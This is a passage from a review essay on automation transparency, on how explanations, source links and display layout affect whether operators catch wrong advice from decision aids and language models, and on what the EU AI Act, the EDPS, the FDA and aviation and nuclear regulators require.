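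Overriding sound advice does little harm if the controller's own solution is also safe. But it adds to the controller's work and loses some of the benefit the automation was meant to bring in heavy traffic. The experiment had only sixteen participants, too few to establish how large these effects would be for working controllers.

### Three experiments with nuclear crews

An ecological display shows the process on its surface, but operators may also need to see what the automation is doing to that process. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft are an extreme case of automation that pilots could not see. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes how software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In both accidents the sensor was faulty. The pilots had no means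 of understanding the system they were fighting, because the cockpit gave no sign that MCAS was acting and the flight crew manual did not mention it.

Boeing considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure but later combined it with the warning for another system. Even the original light would have come on only when MCAS failed, not whenever it acted. Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that all automation should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves many lives, and drivers would gain little from watching it work. The researchers also expect that a display showing everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload its operators.

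Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson examined this balance in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, using three experiments with licensed operating crews. The first two concerned automation that acts on individual parts of the plant. This includes interlocks, which block unsafe actions; controllers, which regulate variables such as temperature and pressure; limitations and protections, which keep readings within set values; and programs, which switch groups of components on or off in sequence.

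Much of this automation is easy to overlook. When an operator tries to start a pump and nothing happens, the pump may be broken, or an interlock may be blocking it because the pressure is too low. If the pump's symbol is labeled "blocked: low pressure", the operator can tell which it is and knows which reading to check.

Making this automation visible improved the crews' performance in both experiments. The third experiment did not repeat the result. Its automation carried out whole operating procedures, and crews saw what it was doing on displays dedicated to the automated agent. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency works for component-level automation and advise caution in extending the principle to automated agents.

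The result has other possible explanations, because the third experiment differed from the first two in more than the kind of automation, including where the information appeared. To compare an agent's actions with the state of the plant, operators have to look back and forth between a separate display and the plant displays, whereas a label on a pump is already beside the thing it describes. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) give this idea some support in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments. They found that the effects of transparency varied with how far the information was integrated into the main task displays, and they advise designers to consider building it into existing interfaces. However, only one of the 17 experiments came from the nuclear industry.

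The two explanations make different predictions.

| Information on display | If the kind of automation matters | If the location matters |
|---|---|---|
| Component automation, among the plant displays | Benefit | Benefit |
| Component automation, on a separate display | Benefit | No benefit |
| Procedure automation, among the plant displays | No benefit | Benefit |
| Procedure automation, on a separate display | No benefit | No benefit |

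The three experiments appear to cover only the first and last rows, where the predictions agree. Testing either of the middle rows would help decide between the predictions.

Overload is another possible explanation. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment, apparently the third of the three, as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. A separate display could add to this burden, so overload and the display's location may be parts of the same explanation.

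Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give details of the 2009 experiment that suggest other reasons. The automation took the plant from a cold start to half of full reactor power. The operators were not used to automation that actively controlled a whole plant, so they may have needed more practice before the agent displays could help. The researchers varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity as well as transparency. An overview display might have given crews much of what they would otherwise have learned from the agent displays.

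The crews may also have needed less help than the researchers expected. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the results for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, and narrowed these down to 17 probable cases. They analysed these cases and reported that performance did not decline under high automation as expected. If crews were already keeping up with the plant, more transparency could have improved their performance only slightly.

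If agents are simply harder to make transparent, designers may need a new method. But if the separate display caused the problem, they could mark the agent's next action on the valve or pump it is about to operate. That change is easier to try, and it would also put the action next to the readings operators need to judge it.

### Disclosure in steps

Designers can usually keep a small set of items on the surface of a display and let operators open the rest when they need it. The hard part is deciding which items belong on the surface. Items that change without warning and could overturn the aid's advice most need to be there, because operators have no other prompt to look for them. Items that help only once an operator is suspicious can go in a lower layer.

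| Item | Where to put it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of the data, and the aid's mode | Surface, beside the recommendation | Accidents such as the *Royal Majesty*; little improvement in detection in the diversion-planning experiments |
| The few current readings that could overturn the advice, with their limits | Surface | Encouraging but indirect, from highlighted maze paths and the solution space diagram |
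| A sign that something has changed or that two sources disagree | Surface, with a link to the details | Indirect, from what students looked up in the prescribing experiment |
| Weights and steps in the aid's reasoning | Surface if time allows, otherwise one action away | Mixed |
| Full reports, histories and source documents | Layer | No direct comparison with the surface |
| Permanent limits of the aid | Training, with a reference page | Mostly judgement |

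The last row covers facts such as an aid's inability to detect birds on a runway. Mosier and colleagues want automation to show such gaps in its data. A permanent notice would do this, but it would take up space and never change, so pilots would soon expect nothing new from it. A notice that appears only when birds are likely would be more likely to catch their attention.

The prescribing experiment supports the idea of using a surface sign to lead operators to a layer, because the alerts directed students to particular handbook entries. But it did not compare showing an entry in a layer with showing the same entry on the surface.

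The sign must also make clear what to open and why. In 2007 an American Airlines MD-82 was climbing out of St Louis when a light came on to show that an engine's starter valve was open. Mosier and colleagues report that the pilots were unsure what the light meant and did not open the relevant checklist. Moments later they received an engine fire alert, which surprised the first officer because he had not expected an open valve to cause a fire. The pilots could see the light, but they needed a handbook to learn what it meant. A message reading "starter valve open: fire risk" would have shown them the important part.

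Letting operators choose when to view an aid's reasoning has less support, because it did not improve accuracy in the experiment by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues. The surface display looks the same whether or not the aid has missed a storm, so operators may not know when to check its reasoning.

Designers can also make the surface change with the situation. Mosier and colleagues suggest that a system should suppress irrelevant information during busy phases such as take-off and landing. This reduces clutter when pilots have the least attention to spare, but it makes a missing warning ambiguous. A pilot who sees no hydraulic warning may not know whether the hydraulics are normal or the system has suppressed the warning. A fixed symbol showing that the system is holding back messages would remove the ambiguity, though it would add one small item to the display.

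A system that sorts information in this way also needs data that the aid did not use, or it will leave out whatever the aid overlooked. On the Northfield flight deck, a simple rule could mark the weather button whenever a new report shows visibility at the recommended airport below the landing minimum. The full report could then stay in its layer, and the crew would know they had a reason to open it.

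## Explanations and source links in AI systems

Most of the aids in the experiments so far followed rules that a designer could write down. The Recommender in the vehicle task, for example, weighed travel time, discoverability and fuel, so its display could show the calculation behind its advice. Many newer aids are *learned models*, programs that adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until their outputs match a set of examples. Such a program contains no line that ranks airports by distance, so a designer who wants to show its reasoning has to generate an explanation by another method. That explanation may not reflect how the model reached its output.

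For a model that reads X-rays, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that seem to have influenced the output most. A *language model*, which generates text, can give reasons for its answer. But it generates them the same way as any other text, so they can be plausible without describing what led to the answer.

Fluent writing can also hide signs that an answer is unreliable. Suppose a language model on a flight deck writes, "Northfield is the nearest suitable airport and the weather there is clear." The sentence reads the same whether the model used a fresh report, a two-hour-old forecast or no weather data at all. A designer can add a link to the weather report, but the crew then have to open it and compare it with the sentence.

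### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make a decision to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They offered this as a reason why explanations had rarely helped people working with an AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. The highlighted path in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues is an exception, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

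On this view, an explanation can be useful even if it does not describe how the model works. The highlighted path proves that an exit is right, regardless of how the model found it. Even a perfectly accurate account of a model's internal calculations might not help people judge its answer.

The argument is less useful where nobody can verify the answer in time. A recruiter, for example, cannot check today whether an applicant will do well next year. In such cases, people may have only their knowledge of how a model works to help them decide whether to trust it, and an explanation might at least reveal that the model relies on something irrelevant. Fok and Weld's condition also concerns whether an explanation makes it possible to check the answer, and the Berlin experiments showed that people may not check even when they can.

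### The document, retrieved passages or a written explanation

An experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of support for checking data extraction, in which an AI reads documents and fills in a table of facts from them. Medical researchers and lawyers use such tools and are often responsible for any errors in the table.

The 162 participants, recruited online in the United States, each judged 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The researchers had used a language model to produce correct answers, then prompted it to write plausible wrong ones. On average, 30 per cent of the answers each person saw were wrong. One article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a large grouse, had cut nest predation from 53 to 22 per cent. The wrong answer about this finding reported a 35 per cent rise in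 breeding success instead.

Participants clicked a button beside each answer to see the supporting information. They were in three groups of 54, which saw different things:

- the whole article, which they could search
- the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and the question
- a language model's written explanation of the answer

| Average per participant | Whole article | Retrieved passages | Written explanation |
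|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
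| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

The calculated rows are based on overall accuracy, acceptance and the 30 per cent of answers that were wrong. Irons and colleagues' own analysis confirms that people with the written explanation were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers than either other group.

Both the passages and the explanation saved time and reduced workload, but neither made a significant difference to overall accuracy or confidence. People with the explanation missed more than half of the errors but felt about as sure of their judgements as everyone else.

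The two calculated rows give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanation. The three groups were therefore about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and differed mainly in how readily they accepted an answer. These figures are approximate because they come from group averages, but they show that groups with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many errors they miss.

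The difference would be even harder to see if the AI made fewer mistakes. Suppose only 5 answers in 100 were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Overall accuracy would be about 95 per cent with the explanation, 90 with the article and 84 with the passages. The explanation would look best, although its users would accept three of the five wrong answers and be no more accurate overall than someone who accepted every answer without checking.

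Irons and colleagues treat an acceptance rate of 70 per cent as appropriate, because 70 per cent of the answers were right. People who had the article accepted 71.5 per cent of the answers, but they still accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones.

The three groups were about equally accurate on single facts, such as where a study took place, but when answers summarised or listed several points, people with the article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. A summary can be wrong because it leaves something out, and a short explanation of it may leave out the same thing.

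### Why the explanation was so persuasive

The written explanation may have raised acceptance partly because of how the researchers produced and described it. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had prompted the language model to justify the answer. The model sometimes argued against the answer anyway, and participants saw those responses. When it did justify a wrong answer, participants had reason to think the argument came from an independent check.

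A model prompted to look for mistakes might have helped people more. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present evidence without a verdict, or that argue both for and against an answer. They cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model's explanation supported those claims. Presenting arguments on both sides has reduced this over-reliance in some experiments but has not eliminated it.

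The passages may have helped people catch errors because the software searched for paragraphs using the words of the AI's answer, but this would not work for every error. If the answer named Alberta as the location of a Scottish study, the search would probably return paragraphs that never mentioned Alberta, which would warn the reader. If the answer gave a real figure from the article but attached it to the wrong year, the search could return a paragraph containing that figure, and the error might look well supported.

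Inconclusive passages could also explain why this group rejected more of the correct answers. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject answers they could not fully check. This tendency is useful when a wrong entry could do serious harm, but it creates extra work when somebody has to investigate every rejected answer. Linking each passage to its place in the article would let people resolve such doubts, but only one group in this experiment could open the article.

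Participants who saw written explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the passages or the article. However, they gave higher trust ratings to the AI that had produced the answers, although all three groups saw answers from the same source. Across all participants, those who trusted that AI more also tended to accept more of its answers (a correlation of 0.57), but trust in the supporting information showed no such relationship. An explanation may therefore reassure people about a system they have not examined, although people may instead have accepted more answers first and then inferred that the system must be good.

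### Links that few people open

A citation in an AI's answer is layered verification information, because readers see the claim immediately but must click at least once to see the evidence. Records of ordinary web use suggest that few people do. The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that, when a Google results page included an AI-written summary, they clicked a source link in the summary on about 1 per cent of visits. Most everyday searches carry little risk, so professionals may well check more often. But designers cannot assume that making a source available is enough to protect readers.

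Citations can affect trust even when people don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) had people ask a commercial chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported lower trust.

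The effect of random citations is more worrying, because a source unrelated to a claim provides no evidence for it. The lower trust among people who checked is harder to interpret. Checking may have exposed poor sources, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, in which people relied less on wrong answers that cited sources. Both could be true, because a link might make most readers more trusting while helping the few who open it to find errors. Suppose people accept 60 per cent of wrong answers without links, but when links are added, those who open them accept 20 per cent and the rest accept 65 per cent.

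| Share of readers who open the link | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 64.6% |
| 11% | 60% |
| 30% | 51.5% |

In this invented example, links do harm unless at least 11 per cent of readers open them. An experimenter who told everyone to check the sources would find a large benefit that might disappear in ordinary use.

Irons and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation. They counted a participant's judgements on an article only if the participant had opened enough of the evidence. One group had to open the full text at least once, and the other two had to open the supporting information for at least four of the five answers. Reluctance to click can therefore explain little of the 60 per cent acceptance of wrong answers. The article and the passages might also protect people less in practice than they did in the experiment, because people may not open them.

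Designers could show the key passage directly below the claim and link to the full source. The results for retrieved passages suggest that this would save time without making people more accepting of errors. However, readers may miss whatever the passage omits. Irons and colleagues cite work by Butcher and colleagues (2024) in which people who used retrieved passages worked faster but overlooked more of the relevant information than people who searched the full text.

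### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

A chatbot that answers questions about a dataset can save people from searching through menus, but it shows them less of the data. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts and filters. Each of the 134 participants, all managers in manufacturing and related industries, used one of the two systems for three tasks about a simulated factory. Both systems drew on the same year of data. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and more capable models have since been released.

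| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The chatbot and the system it was compared with did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or time. The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the harder tasks required people to combine more pieces of information. The chatbot's advantages in accuracy and speed were significantly smaller on the hardest task than on the easiest. The clearest difference between the two systems was the time the chatbot saved on the easiest task.

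Managers who used the chatbot reported a lower workload, though the gap narrowed as the tasks became harder. Figliè and colleagues write that this advantage disappeared as complexity increased, but by their estimates workload was still lower with the chatbot on the hardest task. People who used it may therefore have found that task less demanding without doing it any better. Of the 64 managers with the chatbot, 29 pasted at least part of a task's wording into it. Those 29 finished about 59 seconds faster on average, with no significant difference in accuracy or workload.

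Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard helps with complex tasks because it keeps several readings in view, while a chatbot gives replies one at a time, so people have to remember or reread them. This is the keyhole problem again, since users see only what they ask about. If a sensor had failed for a day, a chatbot might report that day as having the lowest consumption. On a chart, the sudden drop to zero would probably look suspicious.

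The experiment gives only indirect evidence about whether managers would catch such an error. It measured accuracy on the tasks and did not count how many wrong chatbot answers people accepted. Managers also reported how willing they would be to act on the system's output. Those with the chatbot were no more willing than those with the dashboard to act on that output alone, but they were more willing to act after checking with another analytical tool. This is encouraging, but people who say they would want a second source may not consult one when they are busy.

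The managers always did the tasks in order from easiest to hardest, so some of the change may have come from practice, as they learned the dashboard's layout and became quicker with it. The harder tasks also had more than one defensible answer, so the accuracy figures measure how closely people's answers matched the researchers' scoring. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two systems, so that a chatbot answers a question and then opens the chart that supports the answer, but they did not test this.

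### How people cross-check an AI's verdict

A small study recorded what people did when AI verdicts and raw data were both easily available. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people a browser extension for checking statistical claims in an article about films. A panel beside the article offered four tools: an automatic verdict with reasons and a chart, an AI chatbot, the table of 1,724 films, and a tool for building their own charts.

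Participants used the chart builder on 105 of the 156 claims they investigated, more than any other tool. They used the chatbot on 91 claims, the automatic verdict on 90 and the table on 45. Nine people usually started with an AI tool and then confirmed its answer by hand, six worked in the opposite order, and four ran both kinds of check side by side. On 55 occasions, people opened the chart builder after the automatic verdict had finished. Ten participants could often settle a claim with just a chart they had made themselves.

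These participants did far more checking than the web users in the Pew study, but the conditions encouraged it. They knew that the researchers were studying how they verified claims, and they had half an hour for one article. Most had a background in computing, data or engineering, and they rated their experience with data visualisation at 5.7 out of 7. One participant who found charting too demanding avoided the chart builder and relied on AI tools despite trusting them less. The study had only 22 participants and no comparison group, so although it describes how people worked, it cannot show that the extension made anyone more accurate.

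Ten participants stopped checking only when several tools agreed. This rule is sound if the tools can fail separately, but the automatic verdict and the chatbot both relied on AI to interpret the claim, so they could easily misread it in the same way. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem when their chart and map agreed because both used the same receiver. A chart that people build themselves is a better test of the AI's calculation, because they have to decide what to plot, but it cannot reveal an error in the underlying table.

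The article contained two misleading claims and one that the data could not settle. Seven of the 22 participants never judged any claim misleading. Two of those seven looked only at claims the AI had picked out, judged all four true and rated their confidence at 7 out of 7. They may have been right about those four, since participants chose which claims to check. But an AI that selects what to examine can leave a false claim unexamined without giving a wrong verdict on it. For this reason, Thinh and colleagues kept the option to mark claims manually, and participants used it for 73 of the 161 claims they highlighted.

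### Explanations of medical AI

Medicine is a hard test for explanations because doctors often cannot confirm a diagnosis immediately. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether an explanation could at least reveal that a model was using irrelevant information. The study gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

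Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Some clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased model, these areas had little to do with the disease, so an attentive clinician had a reason to reject the prediction.

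| AI model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Changes are measured against an average accuracy of 73 per cent without AI. The heat maps recovered only about two percentage points of the loss caused by the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not whether the patient has pneumonia. To use it as a warning, a clinician must recognise that the highlighted area is irrelevant and conclude that the model is unreliable. The clinicians worked through written cases online, so the experiment may not reflect how they behave on a ward, where they can examine the patient and order another test.

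Other medical studies have mostly found the same difficulty. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) with 92 radiologists. Heat maps on mammograms helped when the AI was right but tended to lead to over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. But the overall differences between the groups were not significant, so this pattern needs confirmation.

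Naiseh and colleagues (2023) compared four kinds of explanation with 41 participants who screened chemotherapy prescriptions. The explanations covered the particular recommendation, the model as a whole, similar examples, or what would have changed the recommendation. Offering different kinds did not significantly improve participants' ability to detect wrong recommendations. The last two kinds did lead participants to engage more with the explanations, which might matter over a longer period than the experiment covered.

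A newer approach shows doctors similar past cases instead of an AI diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) gave 16 orthopaedic specialists X-rays that might show fractured vertebrae, together with similar past cases that could support or contradict their first impression. Romeo and Conti report that such cases can prompt doctors to reflect without replacing their judgement. Unlike a heat map, a past case also gives the doctor something to compare with the present X-ray. But the software still selects which cases to show, and a poor selection could steer the doctor as effectively as a wrong diagnosis.

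Training in the medical task itself may protect people more reliably than explanations do. In a study of wound assessment by Kücking and colleagues (2024), 210 nurses and physicians used an AI aid. Those who had specific training in wound care, or who diagnosed more accurately before seeing the aid's advice, were less likely to agree with it when it was wrong, presumably because they were better able to check the advice against the wound. But the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues showed that expertise reduces the problem without eliminating it.

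### A review of 35 experiments

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias in work with AI, published between January 2015 and April 2025. They conclude that explanations can make users more accepting of a system but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or demanding can reinforce misplaced trust, and so can those that are too simple, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti recommend designs that encourage people to check advice for themselves.

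In a study of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that those with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it. People with minimal knowledge tended to avoid its advice, and those with the most knowledge relied on it more appropriately. Short training that makes people feel familiar with AI without teaching them where it fails could therefore do harm.

Three of the 35 studies found little or no general tendency to follow the AI. Their participants mostly accepted advice that agreed with their existing views. Selten and colleagues (2023), for instance, tested 124 police officers with recommendations that either matched or contradicted the officers' own judgement. People may likewise read an explanation mainly to find reasons to keep the opinion they already have.

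The review gives a useful overview of the research but is weak evidence about the size of any effect. Romeo and Conti compare the findings in words and do not combine them into an overall estimate. The 35 studies include 19,774 participants, but nearly half of them come from Horowitz and Kahn's study, while one of the medical studies had only nine. Many of the studies did not test explanations.

Some of the reviewers' conclusions go further than the evidence. For example, they conclude that risk does not significantly influence automation bias, based largely on one study with 40 participants. But the conflicting results of Loft and colleagues and of Johnson suggest that the effect of risk depends on the task.

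The search for studies was also incomplete. Romeo and Conti acknowledge that their search terms missed several relevant studies, which they added from reference lists and their own files. They included only journal articles in English, which ruled out the conference proceedings where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations. Their rules would have excluded the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, which tested explanations from a language model. Most of the aids in the 35 studies gave a score, a classification or a short recommendation, so the review offers little direct evidence about people who have to check several paragraphs of fluent text.

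## What regulators require operators to be able to check

Developers of decision aids for hospitals, employers and airlines often have to satisfy a regulator. Regulators could require that operators can understand the aid, that they can get the information they need to check it, that this information appears in a particular place, or that operators catch wrong advice. A display can meet any of the first three requirements even if operators still miss wrong advice.

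### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act puts its main design requirements on high-risk systems. These include systems used in fields such as employment and education, and AI built into certain regulated products. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer is usually an organisation, such as a hospital, and the developer can put much of the required information in instructions for use that the doctor on duty may never have read.

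*Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes in its current consolidated form, deals with the people who oversee the system. The developer must enable them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override its output
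- intervene or stop the system safely.

An operator who interprets an output correctly may still be unable to check it. A recruiter may know what a matching score of 90 per cent means but not have access to the applicant's qualifications, which would show that the score is wrong. The duty to enable people to detect anomalies implies that they need some independent information, but the article does not specify what information or where it should appear.

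Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and it qualifies the list above with "as appropriate and proportionate". It gives no explicit reason for leaving layout open, but a single layout is unlikely to suit both a recruitment dashboard and a machine that can injure someone.

The article requires an actual check only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Two people do not guarantee a good check. In Skitka's flight simulation, adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors.

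The duty to keep people aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. An inspector can confirm that a warning is on the screen much more easily than that it changes what people do, and Skitka's students still followed many of the wrong prompts after a warning of this kind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also examine how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. On Article 14 as a whole, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether human oversight is effective.

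Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by the EU's product-safety laws.

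The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover Article 50, a separate part of the Act, so they do not settle what a display must show under Articles 13 and 14. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14, but it is national guidance.

### Doubts from the European Data Protection Supervisor

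In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, questioned several common assumptions about human oversight. The report offers practical advice and does not interpret the law.

One of these assumptions is that transparency and explanations improve oversight. The EDPS objects that explanations usually clarify a system's routine decisions and may not reveal when it faces a case it cannot handle, so a coherent explanation can give people false confidence. The EDPS gives the example of a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. Their accuracy fell significantly when they received wrong recommendations with limited but easy-to-interpret explanations.

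The EDPS still recommends explainable systems, with confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision. This is consistent if explanations help in some conditions and harm in others, but the report gives designers little guidance on which conditions are which. In the vehicle task, for instance, confidence labels did not help people recognise wrong advice.

Another assumption is that people who can see a mistake are free to correct it. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The way the system presented its outputs also made them hard to assess. A better display would have addressed only the last of these problems.

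The EDPS advises designers to choose layouts that avoid both excessive information and oversimplification, and warns that even colours can encourage operators to accept a decision hastily. It gives no more detailed advice on layout because it believes no single model of oversight fits every task and risk. It also recommends regular external audits to examine how far operators depend on the system and whether they should record their own judgement before seeing its output.

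An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising independent judgement, but a rate of agreement alone cannot show whether they were.

### The FDA's condition of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include many decision aids. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted aids that meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

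1. The aid does not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace it.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

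An aid that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make their aids reviewable. An aid that analyzes mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is not exempt even if its explanations are good enough to meet the fourth.

To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the aid needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. This information can be in the software or in its labelling, which may be a separate document. The FDA also recommends that the aid's output include relevant facts about the individual patient and show which data are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

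The facts about the patient are the most likely to expose a mistake in a particular case. A doctor who has read that an aid performed well in a clinical trial cannot tell from that whether it has the right kidney result for their patient.

The FDA's examples, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), show that it expects access to evidence as well as an explanation of how an aid works. One aid, which ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, can satisfy the fourth criterion because it identifies the full study reports and the studies that best match the patient. A similar aid for depression fails because it identifies neither.

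The FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by prioritising the information most relevant to the decision and making further detail available. It does not specify which items to prioritise and which to leave as further detail. It asks for a level of detail that suits the user and the setting, and it allows other approaches that still make independent review possible.

### Urgent decisions and the latest revision

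An aid for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore classed as a device, so the safeguard does not depend on clinicians checking the alarm.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical", so it is unclear which aids count. An aid that predicts future heart problems from a patient's blood pressure, smoking and other data may escape enforcement, but one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours may not. Having enough time also does not ensure that operators check an aid. The students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell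 and colleagues had no time limit, yet they often skipped the check.

The FDA made the main changes on 6 January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance. The current version, issued on 29 January, makes a minor correction, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion. The FDA's website still listed the January guidance as final in early September.

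*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions. Under the 2022 version, an aid counted as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the aid meets the other criteria. The new version also appears to let developers describe their algorithms in less detail. The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to make no practical difference, because failing either criterion already makes an aid a device.

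The change on single recommendations could reduce checking, because a doctor who sees one treatment has less reason to look for another, like the pilots whom Layton and colleagues gave a single route. But the new policy covers only cases with one appropriate option, where adding unsuitable treatments to the list would not give the doctor a useful comparison. If the aid wrongly identifies a case as one of these, the doctor may miss a suitable alternative.

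### Flight decks and control rooms

US rules for airliners are more specific about layout, at least for autopilots. Section 25.1329 of the Federal Aviation Administration's airworthiness standards requires an indication of the autoflight system's current mode, including armed modes and changes the system makes itself. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, and each pilot must be able to see the indications.

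This requirement addresses the kind of mode confusion that contributed to the Strasbourg accident. It would not require the main display to show the age of the Northfield forecast, because the forecast is an input to a decision aid, not an autopilot mode. Section 25.1302 is broader and requires the information pilots need for their tasks to be accessible in a way that suits the urgency, frequency and duration of those tasks. A weather page two menus down might be acceptable when the aircraft has an hour's spare fuel, but not on final approach.

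After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission added to section 50.34(f) of its licensing rules a requirement for a console that displays a minimum set of readings defining the plant's safety status, with a fuller range of readings and trends available on demand. The console also had to indicate when the plant was approaching or exceeding its limits. A separate item called for an automatic indication when a safety system had been bypassed, which lets operators check the state of the automation as well as the plant.

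The commission's guidance for reviewing control rooms, NUREG-0711, also calls for developers to test the complete design with operating crews in a simulator, in scenarios that include instrument failures. These tests come closer than a review of the screens alone to checking whether crews detect wrong advice, but the guidance does not set a general rate at which they must do so.

### Complying without checking

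The table compares the texts. The EDPS report is advice, while the others set legal requirements or explain how to meet them.

| Text | Understandable aid | Access to verification information | Particular layout | Proof that operators detect wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
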